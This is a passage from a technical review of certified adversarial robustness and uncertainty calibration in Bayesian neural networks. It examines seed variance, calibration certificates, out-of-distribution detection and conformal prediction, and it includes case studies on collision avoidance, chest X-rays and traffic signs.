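The MNIST results use the same ε. The ordinary network is 23 points ahead of the BNN, but it is deeper and convolutional, whereas the BNN has a single fully connected hidden layer. The Bayesian approach may therefore account for little of the gap.

The CIFAR-10 radii differ, but a certificate at 2/255 also covers the smaller ball at 1/255, so the ordinary network's certified accuracy at 1/255 is at least 55.99%. The ordinary network is ahead of the BNN on both measures. Wicker and colleagues called the BNN's 50% certified accuracy comparable to the state of the art, citing work from 2019. By 2021, published IBP training of ordinary networks had reached 52.85% at 2/255. The BNN has no result at 8/255, the usual test radius, and its certified accuracy there could be anything from zero to 50%.

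A radius of 8/255 remains difficult even for ordinary networks. Gowal and colleagues certified about 32% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius in 2018, and TAPS added about three percentage points. Melis and colleagues note that SortNet, a network designed so that its outputs cannot change faster than its inputs, does particularly well at 8/255 but is less competitive at smaller radii.

The MNIST results in *CTBENCH* also show the benefit of certified training. An ordinary network trained with PGD had an accuracy of 98.97% under attack, but the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The IBP network's accuracy under attack was slightly lower, at 98.27%, and its certified accuracy was 98.26%. IBP training removed almost all the uncertainty about the network's robustness, which is well worth a loss of 0.7 points of accuracy under attack on a dataset as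 easy as MNIST.

### How much a single run can show

Wicker and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some of the differences they found could be due to the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. Le and Cao (2026) measured this effect on ordinary networks in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, stopping each at 99.4% accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment on Mars photographs in which the network must detect frost.

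| Data | ε | Mean certified accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation of clean accuracy was only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness of up to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval.

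These large deviations partly reflect the choice of ε. On MNIST, the mean certified accuracy falls by about 59 points between ε = 0.006 and ε = 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a variation of about 0.001 in the radius, which is 14% of 0.007. Changing the seed had a moderate effect on the networks' certified radii but a large effect on certified accuracy, because accuracy falls steeply with ε in this range. On the Mars images, 11.8 was the highest of six standard deviations, and the other five were between 4.9 and 6.3.

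Le and Cao also used ordinary rather than certified training, which may matter even more. *CTBENCH* gives some indirect evidence that certified training is more stable. Its certified accuracies differ from the originally published ones by 0.15 points for TAPS at 8/255, 0.3 points for IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.1, and 3.1 points for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Some of these differences must come from better tuning, and all are far smaller than 28.9 points. However, they don't measure seed variance, and a BNN's variance may not be equally low.

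The number of runs needed to compare two methods depends heavily on this variance. Suppose the methods truly differ by five points, and a researcher wants that difference to be twice its standard error. If the standard deviation across seeds is 1 point, one run of each method is enough. If it is 3 points, the researcher needs three runs of each, and if it is 28.9 points, about 270.

By this standard, the main result of Wicker and colleagues is secure. Certified accuracy on MNIST was zero for all five inference methods with standard training, and robust training roughly doubled the radius on three datasets. Seeds that change the radius by 14% could not plausibly produce such a consistent pattern. The ranking of the inference methods and the gains of 4% and 5% from the continuous distributions are much less certain. The six-point gap between the BNN and the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 could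 also be partly due to chance, although the ordinary network's result was for a ball twice as wide.

A developer could also train networks from many seeds and deploy the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune, but the certificates remain valid because they apply to the particular network in use, regardless of how the developer found it. The developer may, however, overestimate how many new inputs can be certified. When Le and Cao divided their test images into two halves, the correlation between the networks' scores on the two halves was at least 0.966 on MNIST, but as low as 0.311 on the Mars images. Each half had only 50 images, so chance may explain much of the low figure. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing the network on one dataset and reporting its certified accuracy on another.

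Independent retraining would be a stronger check than any of these calculations. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations of IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP in a single codebase to rule out software differences as the cause of their own improvements. It is unclear whether anyone has similarly retrained the certified BNNs of 2021 or extended their training method to larger networks.

### Averaging and Bayesian inference

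A BNN averages several networks obtained through Bayesian inference. An ensemble of separately trained ordinary networks also averages, so a BNN's advantage over a single ordinary network does not show that Bayesian inference is useful.

Averaging the networks' predictions can raise or lower certified accuracy. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, each network's lower bound on the true class's probability is either 0.8 or 0.3, and a certificate requires a bound above 0.5. If 70% of the networks have the higher bound on an image, the average is 0.65 and the averaged decision is certified, whereas a single random network would be certified only 70% of the time. If 30% have the higher bound, the average is 0.45 and the certificate fails, although a single random network would be certified 30% of the time. Averaging helps on images that most networks handle well and hurts on the others. It also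 makes the result depend less on any one network, which would be valuable if results vary widely across seeds.

Draws from one variational posterior may not provide this stability, because they all come from a single training run and an unlucky seed can affect all of them. Networks trained separately do not share a seed. An ensemble of them may even approximate the exact posterior better than the variational posterior does, given how closely such an ensemble matched HMC in the experiments of Izmailov and colleagues.

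The spread of the weights can also make a BNN harder to certify. IBP computes the radius of a hidden unit in the first layer as ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. In an ordinary network, unneeded weights can be zero and add nothing to the radius. If they instead have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 in a BNN, their average absolute value is about 0.008. At ε = 0.1, 784 such weights add an average of 784 × 0.1 × 0.008 ≈ 0.63 to the radius.

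In any one sampled network, an attacker could move the unit that far. But the random weights have different signs in different networks, so no single perturbation does this to all of them. The certificate that Wicker and colleagues use does not account for this, because it allows a separate worst input for each network. This puts a posterior with wide uncertainty at a disadvantage even when its averaged decision is safe. Wicker and colleagues multiplied the scale of their priors by 10 or more for the variational methods, and by 500 for HMC, because narrower priors gave poor uncertainty estimates. This choice may have lowered their certified accuracy, but they did not test whether it did.

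The published comparisons do not isolate the effect of Bayesian inference. Wicker and colleagues compared BNNs with one another but trained no ordinary network or ensemble with the same loss. Arce and colleagues' tables include only BNN defences, so their results concern the attack channel. Liu and colleagues included a non-Bayesian averaging baseline, random self-ensemble, which adds Gaussian noise to each layer's inputs. Adv-BNN was 14 percentage points more accurate than this baseline on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.035, but the baseline had no adversarial training.

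Liu and colleagues also found that a BNN without adversarial training was no more robust than an undefended ordinary network, so the protection in these experiments came mainly from training on attacks. The two undefended networks had similar weaknesses. Adversarial examples made for one reduced the other's accuracy by about 85% as much as a direct attack would have. Among the networks with defences, the figure was 50% to 60%.

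A simple, direct test could show whether Bayesian inference improves certified accuracy, or at least improves the uncertainty estimates without lowering certified accuracy. One would train 20 ordinary networks with IBP from different seeds, average their predictions and certify the average with the same theorem that Wicker and colleagues use for a BNN. One would then compare the results with those of a BNN that has the same architecture, training loss and number of networks.

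### Computing costs

Wicker and colleagues ran all their experiments on one consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA 2080 Ti. They give no run times, but their settings allow a rough comparison of training compute. The variational methods made 20 passes through the MNIST training set. HMC made 625, because it drew 25 samples with 25 steps between samples and used the full training set at every step. HMC's accuracy depends on a long run, and 25 samples is very few, so its results may not represent the exact robust posterior.

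PGD training takes roughly four times as much computation as IBP training. An IBP update needs about six passes through the network. Three are forward, one for the clean images and two for the bounds, and three are backward. A PGD update needs 24 passes, of which 20 are for the ten-step attack that Wicker and colleagues used and four are for training on the clean and attacked images.

The compute needed for a prediction is proportional to the number of sampled networks. Liu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 were enough for Adv-BNN, and Zimmermann used 40. With 20 networks, a prediction takes 20 forward passes and its IBP certificate about 40 more, compared with three in total for an ordinary network. The passes can run in parallel, so the delay can be less than 20 times as long if the hardware has spare capacity.

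Storage is a smaller problem. The certificate applies to a fixed set of networks, and the 20 MNIST networks contain about 8.1 million weights in total. Instead of storing every weight, a developer can store the means and standard deviations and the random seeds that generate the networks.

Tighter verification is much slower. *CTBENCH* limits verification to 1,000 seconds per image, so checking 20 networks one after another could take more than five and a half hours for a single image.

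## Calibration and the certification of uncertainty

Training BNNs with IBP makes them certifiable and, according to Wicker and colleagues, "can also be beneficial for uncertainty calibration". They base this on how confident the BNNs were on images from another dataset.

### Familiar and foreign images

Wicker and colleagues compared the entropy of predictions on ordinary test images with the entropy on unfamiliar kinds of images (clothing for the digit networks, house numbers for the CIFAR-10 networks). Entropy should be higher on the unfamiliar images.

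| Training data | Inference method | Standard training | IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC, SWAG, NoisyAdam, VOGN, Bayes by Backprop | Less uncertain about clothing | More uncertain about clothing, still confident on digits |
| CIFAR-10 | NoisyAdam, VOGN | More confident on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 | More confident on CIFAR-10 than on house numbers |
| CIFAR-10 | SWAG | More confident on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 | Order not reversed |

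For MNIST, they also computed a likelihood ratio, the average softmax probability on clothing images divided by the average on digits. A ratio of 1 means the network is equally confident on both, and a lower ratio is better. IBP training consistently lowered the ratio.

SWAG is an exception. It gave the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it remained more confident on images of house numbers than on the images it was trained to classify.

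Wicker and colleagues describe their measure as the entropy of the posterior predictive, but the formula they print averages the entropies of the individual networks, so it ignores differences between the networks' predictions. If their code follows the formula, the results show that individual networks became less confident in their predictions on foreign images, which can also happen with an ordinary network. The results would not show that predictions varied more across the sampled networks, which is the kind of uncertainty a BNN adds.

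### Better separation, worse calibration

Tests on foreign images can show that a network separates them from familiar ones, but not that it is calibrated, because foreign images have no correct label to check its confidence against.

A hypothetical ten-class model is right on 90% of familiar images both before and after a change in training. Its confidence is the same on every familiar image, and it spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes.

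| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar images | 90% | 90% |
| Confidence on familiar images | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Confidence on foreign images | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Entropy on familiar images | 0.54 | 1.27 |
| Entropy on foreign images | 0.94 | 1.99 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0.20 |

Entropy on foreign images has doubled and the likelihood ratio has improved, but the model, which was perfectly calibrated, is now underconfident by 20 points. A system that refers every case with a confidence below 0.8 to a human would have handled all the familiar images itself before the change and would refer all of them afterwards.

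Wicker and colleagues report neither ECE nor a Brier score, so their results do not show that IBP training improves calibration in this sense. It is unclear whether later work on the same training method has measured either.

### Lower confidence everywhere

IBP training could raise entropy on foreign images simply by lowering confidence on all images. As an illustration not taken from the paper, suppose a two-class network classifies every training image correctly with a margin of 1.5, and training can only scale the logits up or down. IBP's lower bound on the margin is 1 for some images and −1 for the others. Standard training keeps scaling the logits up, so confidence approaches 100%, matching the accuracy.

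With the robust likelihood at λ = 0.25, the best scale depends on how often the bound is negative. Confidence on the clean images still ends up above 0.99 if the bound is negative on a quarter of the images, but settles at about 0.86 if it is negative on half of them, even though the network classifies every clean image correctly. Some or all of the images with negative bounds may be safe, so loose bounds alone can make the network underconfident.

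This agrees with one detail of the published results. The best certified accuracy was about 75% on MNIST, where the BNNs stayed confident on digits, and about 50% on CIFAR-10, where IBP training raised predictive entropy for every method. Wicker and colleagues suggest that the higher entropy on CIFAR-10 may indicate better calibration, because a network that is about 60% accurate should not be very confident. That is reasonable, but checking it requires comparing average confidence with accuracy.

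*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto et al., 2024) provides more direct evidence from ordinary networks, using attacks that change a network's confidence without changing its predicted label. The table gives the ECE, computed with the same number of images in each bin, for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet at ε = 2/255.

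| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ImageNet, standard training | ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06% | 20.69% | 3.70% | 9.03% |
| Raise confidence in the predicted label | 5.19% | 11.92% | 23.72% | 0.91% |
| Lower confidence in the predicted label | 11.87% | 25.59% | 25.17% | 13.54% |
| Lower confidence in the true label | 18.79% | 23.51% | 47.23% | 11.62% |

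Without an attack, the adversarially trained networks were much worse calibrated than the standard ones. Raising their confidence reduced the calibration error, so they had mostly been underconfident. On ImageNet, the attack nearly removed this error.

These networks were neither Bayesian nor trained with IBP. Emde and colleagues also cite work from 2022 that found robust models better calibrated. Still, the table shows that robust training can cause the underconfidence that would not show up in entropy plots.

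IBP bounds on confidence don't always have this effect. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained ordinary networks with a penalty on the highest confidence that IBP allows around out-of-distribution images. On MNIST, the resulting network had an average confidence of 98.4%, close to its accuracy of 98.7%. On CIFAR-10, the full penalty left accuracy at 90.1%, the same as with standard training, but strongly reduced confidence on CIFAR-10 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to the out-of-distribution training images, some of which showed objects from the CIFAR-10 classes. When the network could not tell these images from CIFAR-10 images, lowering its confidence on one group also lowered it on the other.

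### Certifying calibration

The attacks in the table raise the ECE of a standard ImageNet network from 3.70% to 47.23% without changing any labels. Emde and colleagues give the example of a lender that prices loans using a model's confidence. An attacker could make the lender misjudge its overall risk while the model's accuracy looked normal. If the lender monitors calibration, the attacker could also raise the measured error enough to force the lender to take the model out of service.

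To bound this damage, Emde and colleagues need two certificates for each input. One shows that the label cannot change within the ball, and the other gives a lowest and highest confidence, l and u. The worst Brier score then has a closed form. The attacker gives each correct prediction its lowest confidence and each wrong prediction its highest:

certified Brier score = average of (1 − l)² over correct predictions and u² over wrong ones

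For example, suppose a model makes ten predictions with a confidence of 0.8, eight of them correct, and an attacker can change each confidence by up to 0.1. The ECE starts at 0 and the Brier score at 0.16. In the worst case, the attacker lowers the confidence of the eight correct predictions to 0.7 and raises that of the two wrong ones to 0.9. The Brier score then rises to 0.234, and the ECE rises to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42.

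The ECE is harder to bound because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. For example, if three quarters of the predictions are correct and the attacker can move each confidence only between 0.72 and 0.78, every prediction stays in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8. The confidences that give the worst Brier score then produce an ECE of only 0.015, while moving every confidence to 0.78 produces an ECE of 0.03.

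Emde and colleagues therefore search over both the confidences and their assignment to bins. This is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their solver, ADMM, splits the problem into simpler ones and alternates between them, which takes minutes. They call the result the approximate certified calibration error. It is not a proven upper bound, because it can be lower than the true worst case if the solver misses the maximum. A gradient-based search did miss it in some cases, since ADMM found errors up to about 0.2 higher. The result can also be higher than the true worst case, because the certified range of confidences may include values that no input in the ball produces.

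The experiments used randomised smoothing on ordinary networks, so the radii are Euclidean. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 guarantees only about ε = 2.3/255 in the maximum norm. Emde and colleagues compared standard adversarial training for smoothed networks with adversarial calibration training, which trains the network on perturbations chosen to maximise the calibration error.

| Euclidean radius, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
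|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy of the models compared | 83–86% | 74–78% | 56–59% | 35–38% |
| Calibration error, adversarial training | 10.90% | 27.83% | 49.30% | 56.36% |
| Calibration error, adversarial training with extra fine-tuning | 9.99% | 27.15% | 42.72% | 51.71% |
| Calibration error, adversarial calibration training | 10.06% | 27.22% | 42.16% | 47.08% |

Most of the improvement at a radius of 0.5 comes from the extra fine-tuning, because ordinary adversarial training with that fine-tuning achieves nearly the same result. Calibration training has a clear advantage only at a radius of 1. On ImageNet, its gains are one or two points.

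In absolute terms, the calibration error reaches 42%, so the model's stated confidence is a poor indicator of how often it is right. The figures also cover only images whose label has a certificate, so they don't measure how reliable the model's confidence is on the rest.

The closed-form Brier bound would work for a BNN with a fixed set of sampled networks, because averaged IBP bounds provide both certificates. For the small network in the background section at ε = 0.1, the IBP upper bound on the margin is 1.4 + 0.65 = 2.05. The network's confidence in class 1 therefore stays between 0.587 and 0.886 throughout the ball. If class 1 is correct, the network's contribution to the Brier score is 0.053 on the clean input and at most 0.171 under attack.

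### Certified low confidence on foreign inputs

For an image that belongs to none of the training classes, the useful guarantee is an upper limit on the network's confidence. Certifying that the label stays the same is useless, because any label is wrong. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) gave such a limit for inputs far from the training data, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found its guarantees vacuous for perturbations measured in the maximum norm, even around random noise.

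GOOD uses interval bound propagation (IBP) to bound the difference between every pair of logits, which also bounds the network's confidence. For one picture of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, the confidence in every class is guaranteed to stay below 22.7% when each pixel changes by up to 0.01. With ten classes, the confidence in the most likely class is always at least 10%.

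Detection of foreign images is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random foreign one. The guaranteed AUC replaces each foreign image's confidence with its certified upper bound. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, GOOD reached a guaranteed AUC of 98.1% against CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.03, with an accuracy of 96.3%. A digit classifier's guaranteed AUC against handwritten letters was only 3.3% at ε = 0.3, although its AUC without an attack was 99.0%.

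GOOD needs a fairly shallow network to keep IBP's bounds tight, which limits accuracy. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this by training two networks. One is an unrestricted classifier. The other is a small discriminator, trained with IBP, that estimates the probability d(x) that an input is familiar. For K classes, the combined prediction is

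p(y | x) = d(x) · classifier(y | x) + (1 − d(x)) / K

The classifier's probability never exceeds 1, so the combined confidence is at most d + (1 − d)/K under any attack on the classifier. If IBP bounds d below 0.2 throughout the ball, confidence in a ten-class problem stays below 0.28. The table gives results at ε = 0.01. The restricted ImageNet set contains nine types of animal.

| Method | Familiar and foreign images | Accuracy | AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
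|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | CIFAR-10, house numbers | 95.01% | 93.8% | 0% |
| GOOD, retrained | CIFAR-10, house numbers | 87.39% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Classifier with discriminator | CIFAR-10, house numbers | 94.99% | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| Classifier with discriminator | Restricted ImageNet, flowers | 97.25% | 96.9% | 57.5% |

The guarantee has almost no effect on accuracy, unlike certified robustness on familiar images. The bounds are also tight, since an attack lowered the AUC on house numbers to 54.1%, less than one point above the guaranteed value.

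The discriminator involves a trade-off, because a low d also reduces confidence on familiar images. Meinke and colleagues therefore shift its output upwards after training. For CIFAR-10, the shift multiplies the odds that an input is familiar by e³, or about 20. This raises d from 0.5 to 0.95 for a familiar image, but it also raises a foreign image's certified limit on d from 0.05 to 0.51, which increases that image's highest possible confidence from 0.15 to 0.56.

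The bound does not require the classifier to be an ordinary network, so a BNN could take its place. Any certificate for the BNN's decision would remain valid, because the formula multiplies every class probability by the same positive number and adds the same constant, which preserves their order. The resulting model would combine certified labels on familiar inputs with certified low confidence on unfamiliar ones.

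However, the certified radius is small. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) argues that certified detectors cannot yet compete with adversarially trained ones at ε = 8/255.

### Robust conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single confidence, and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability. Suppose the target is 90% and a developer has 999 held-out images. The developer records the probability the model gives each image's true label and takes the 100th lowest value as a threshold q. For a new image, the set contains every label with a probability of at least q. If the new image comes from the same source, its true label's probability is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 values, so it falls below q at most 10% of the time.

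As *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) points out, this guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is. A poor model gives larger sets. For a BNN, the guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how close the approximate posterior is to the exact one. But an attack breaks the assumption that new images resemble the held-out ones and can greatly reduce coverage, the share of sets that contain the true label.

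The robust version includes every label whose probability could reach q somewhere in the ε-ball around the received image. The original image lies in that ball, so if the ordinary set for the original contained the true label, the robust set for the received image does too. Suppose q is 0.2 and the received image has class probabilities of 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12, with upper bounds of 0.85, 0.31 and 0.19. The ordinary set contains only the first class, but the robust set also contains the second, because its upper bound is above 0.2. Loose bounds enlarge the sets but never invalidate the guarantee. If the bound were 1 for every class, every set would contain all the labels.

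Early methods took their bounds from randomised smoothing, which tends to produce large prediction sets, according to *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023). In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary, Hosseini and Kuipers (2024) use network verifiers instead, which extends the method to the maximum norm and to regression. They report coverage above the target in every case and smaller sets than earlier methods. The averaged IBP bounds of a BNN would also work here.

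If the robust prediction sets are too large, a developer can keep the ordinary ones and certify how far an attack can reduce their coverage. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) describes how to do this with extra held-out data, which is used to find a range that contains the coverage under attack with high probability.

Reducing the computation can weaken the guarantee. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) adds noise to each input only once. Its coverage guarantee holds on average over that noise, so an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the guarantee.

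### Handing uncertain cases to a human

A system that refers doubtful cases to a human acts on a prediction only if its confidence reaches a threshold. A certificate that covers only the label does not show whether the system will act on it. Without changing any label, an attacker could raise the confidence of a wrong prediction above the threshold, so that no human sees it, or lower the confidence of thousands of correct ones and overwhelm the human reviewers.

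The system therefore also needs bounds on confidence. The small network's confidence lies between 0.587 and 0.886 throughout the ball. With a threshold of 0.55, the system acts on every input in the ball, and with a threshold of 0.9, it refers every one. With a threshold of 0.7, the bounds don't determine whether it acts or refers, and a cautious system would refer the case. A deployed system computes these bounds in a ball around the input it receives. This is enough because the original input also lies in that ball.

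For foreign inputs, the guaranteed AUC is not enough, because it averages over all thresholds and a deployed system uses only one. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, Meinke and colleagues found that no existing method, including their own, could give a useful bound on the share of foreign images that an attacker can push above that threshold.

Conformal sets have a similar gap because their coverage is averaged over all cases. A natural rule is to act when the set contains one label and refer the case otherwise. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sets contain the true label, which meets the promised coverage of 90%. If 400 sets contain a single label and all 100 misses are among them, the system is wrong in 25% of the cases it handles alone. The developer has to measure the error rate on those cases separately.

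### Accuracy, calibration and certificates together

A safety-critical BNN should be accurate, calibrated and certified, but the main experiments measure different combinations of these properties.

| Work | Networks | Reported together |
|---|---|---|
| Wicker and colleagues (2021) | BNNs trained with IBP | Clean accuracy, certified accuracy, entropy on foreign images |
| Emde and colleagues | Ordinary networks with smoothing | Certified accuracy, certified Brier score, approximate certified calibration error |
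| Bitterwolf and colleagues | Ordinary networks, IBP on foreign images | Clean accuracy, average confidence, certified confidence on foreign images |
| Meinke and colleagues | Ordinary classifiers with a discriminator | Clean accuracy, certified separation of foreign images |

Only Emde and colleagues measured how calibration and certified accuracy vary together. At small radii, models with high certified accuracy also tended to have low certified calibration error. At large radii, the relationship reversed. They suggest that this is because a large certified radius requires a wide gap between the two most probable classes, which can make a model overconfident, but they did not test this. Loose bounds in IBP training may instead make a model underconfident, so these findings may not carry over to the BNNs of Wicker and colleagues.

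Underconfidence is fairly easy to correct after training. A form of temperature scaling, a standard calibration method, raises the BNN's averaged class probabilities to a fixed power, chosen on held-out data, and rescales them to sum to 1. This preserves the order of the classes at every input, so accuracy and every certificate for the decision stay the same, though bounds on confidence need recomputing.

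In the earlier example, a power of 1.44 raises confidence on familiar images from 0.7 back to 0.9 and returns the ECE to zero. Confidence on foreign images rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so the likelihood ratio is 0.66, still better than the original 0.89. The improvement that Wicker and colleagues saw on foreign images could therefore be useful even if IBP training makes a BNN underconfident. Measuring the ECE and the likelihood ratio after such a correction would show how much of the improvement remains.

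## Case studies in aviation, medicine, driving and control

Most of the certificates described so far concern digits, clothing or small photographs, where mistakes are harmless. Wicker, Patane and colleagues also applied the weight-box method, which adds up the posterior probability of regions of safe weights, to aircraft collision avoidance, chest X-rays and traffic signs. They published this work as a preprint in 2023 and as a conference paper with different experiments in 2024. Other research certifies BNNs that make repeated decisions, each affecting the next.

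### Airborne collision avoidance

A horizontal collision avoidance system tells an aircraft how to respond to an approaching one. It either reports no conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. For the preprint, Wicker and colleagues followed an existing design that divides the possible encounters into 40 datasets, and trained a BNN with a single hidden layer of 125 units on each. They give the size of each BNN as about 5,000 parameters, although four inputs, 125 hidden units and five outputs require only 1,255 weights and biases.

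The aviation case study divided the whole input space into about 1.8 million boxes and computed bounds on P_safe, the posterior probability that a sampled network gives the correct advisory throughout a box. Every encounter in the system's range falls into some box, so the result does not depend on a representative sample of test cases. Small errors in the measured position or heading of the other aircraft are a hazard in flight, but they usually leave the encounter in the same box, where the same bounds apply.

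They called a box safe if P_safe was provably above 0.98 and unsafe if it was provably below 0.05.

| Correct advisory | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 77.9% | 21.1% | 0.9% |
| Weak left | 79.3% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| Weak right | 79.7% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Strong left | 53.4% | 34.0% | 12.5% |
| Strong right | 55.0% | 37.0% | 7.9% |
| All boxes | 73.6% | 20.5% | 5.9% |

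The last row sums the published counts because the printed total is slightly too low. The networks had no robust training, so any robustness came from ordinary inference, and the guarantee came from later analysis.

The system's accuracy was 92%. Wicker and colleagues conclude that about 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust, but that figure includes the undecided boxes, some of which may be safe. Unsafe boxes made up 20.5% of the total. If the accuracy refers to the same boxes, at most 8 of those 20.5 percentage points are errors, so between about 12.5% and 18% of decisions were correct but not robust.

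Wicker and colleagues suspect that the strong turns did worst because the dataset contains fewer examples of them. Another possible cause is that each box has only one correct advisory, which may differ from that of a neighbouring box. A network that slightly misplaces the boundary between two such boxes fails on one of them, even if its advice would be right for an almost identical encounter. An advisory that applies to a small region has a larger share of its boxes along such boundaries.

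More seriously, the weight boxes seem too small, as in the preprint's image experiments. The stated settings are again five boxes extending 2.5 standard deviations on each side. With 1,255 independent Gaussian weights, five such boxes hold less than one millionth of the posterior. That is too little to prove that P_safe is above 0.98, or that it is below 0.05, which requires unsafe weight boxes holding 95% of the posterior. Unless the boxes were much wider than stated, the percentages are not valid certificates.

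The preprint also gives bounds on the averaged prediction for larger input boxes, with a radius of 0.125. For the variational BNNs, the upper and lower bounds were 0.08 apart on average. This figure also conflicts with the stated settings, because the gap can't be smaller than the posterior probability outside the weight boxes. The HMC posteriors do not have this problem. Their bounds were 0.11 apart on average, and their average lower bound was higher than that of the variational BNNs.

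In the conference paper, Wicker and colleagues varied the width of the weight boxes and compared standard with robust training. With the robust likelihood, a single box was enough to give an average lower bound on P_safe of about 0.8 over 1,000 test encounters. This is plausible for a network of this size, since a box centred on the posterior mean holds 80% of the probability if it extends about 3.75 standard deviations on each side. A box centred on a sampled network must be somewhat wider to hold as much.

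Even a valid bound of 0.98 would be weak for aviation if the system drew a new network for each advisory, because it would allow one wrong advisory in 50. The certificates also cover only one advisory at a time, so they do not show that two aircraft following a sequence of advisories will avoid a collision.

### Chest X-rays

PneumoniaMNIST is a public set of greyscale chest X-rays with two classes, normal and pneumonia. Its images come at several resolutions, so it is useful for testing how well certification works on larger inputs. Wicker and colleagues trained a BNN with two convolutional layers, a pooling layer and a fully connected layer of 50 units. They used the robust likelihood for every X-ray network to obtain non-trivial certificates, so these guarantees depend on robust training as well as the analysis done after it.

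They computed lower bounds on the averaged probability of the correct class. They attribute the sharp fall in these bounds at higher resolutions to looser bound propagation. The bounds were still non-trivial at 128 × 128 pixels (16,384 input values), but the method could not certify anything useful at 224 × 224 pixels (50,176 values).

A "non-trivial" bound can still be too weak to certify a diagnosis. In the preprint, a bound counts as non-vacuous if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, but certifying the more probable of two diagnoses requires a lower bound above 0.5. The result shows that the calculation still provides some information for images of 16,384 pixels, but not that it can certify most diagnoses at that size.

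A hospital might reasonably use a different decision rule. If missing a case of pneumonia is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the best rule is to treat whenever the probability of pneumonia exceeds 0.2. A lower bound of 0.3 on that probability would then certify the decision to treat, but not pneumonia as the more likely diagnosis. Wicker and colleagues note that their framework extends to other losses, which would matter here.

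They also tested whether the BNN was provably uncertain about images that are not X-rays. It abstained on an image if neither class could reach a probability of 0.8 anywhere in the ε-ball. At very small ε, it abstained on many more handwritten digits than pictures of clothing. A hospital system is more likely to receive an X-ray of another body part, or of a lung disease other than pneumonia. These images look far more like the training data than digits or clothing do, so certifying uncertainty about them would probably be harder.

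The ε-ball is also a poor match for most of the variation between hospitals. A different machine, exposure setting or patient position can change many pixels by far more than a small ε. The certificate is relevant to faint sensor noise and to tampering with a stored image, if the changes stay within ε.

### Traffic signs and driving controllers

The traffic-sign experiments show how much robust training can reduce accuracy. In the preprint, Wicker and colleagues trained a convolutional BNN with 471,000 parameters to distinguish a 50 km/h speed limit sign from a construction warning in colour images with 2,352 input values. The conference paper used three classes of sign and a different network.

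| Experiment | Training | Test accuracy | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes (2023) | Standard | 98% | None for any tested image |
| Two classes (2023) | Robust likelihood | 72% | 53.8% of 250 images at ε = 2/255 |
| Three classes (2024) | Robust likelihood | 96% | Non-trivial bounds up to ε = 0.001 |

In the two-class experiment, robust training raised errors from 20 to 280 per 1,000 signs. Wicker and colleagues accept that this network is not accurate enough to deploy. The later network is much more accurate, but its certified radius is about an eighth as large, which is less than one brightness step of an 8-bit image. The two experiments use different classes and networks, so they don't isolate the effect of the radius on accuracy. The weight-box problem also puts the 53.8% in doubt.

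The preprint reports certified uncertainty on 398 of 400 random-noise images, eight of ten nonsense signs and nine of ten foreign signs. Here, the network counted as uncertain if neither class could exceed a probability of 0.55. With two classes, the higher probability is always at least 0.5, so the network had to be almost evenly split. Wicker and colleagues describe its uncertainty on the noise images as correctly calibrated, but an underconfident network could pass the same test. The weight-box problem also applies to these certificates.

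Road signs may be dirty, faded, partly hidden or covered with stickers. These defects change some pixels by much more than 2/255, and glare or blur can change most of the image. The tested balls therefore leave out the most common causes of misread signs.

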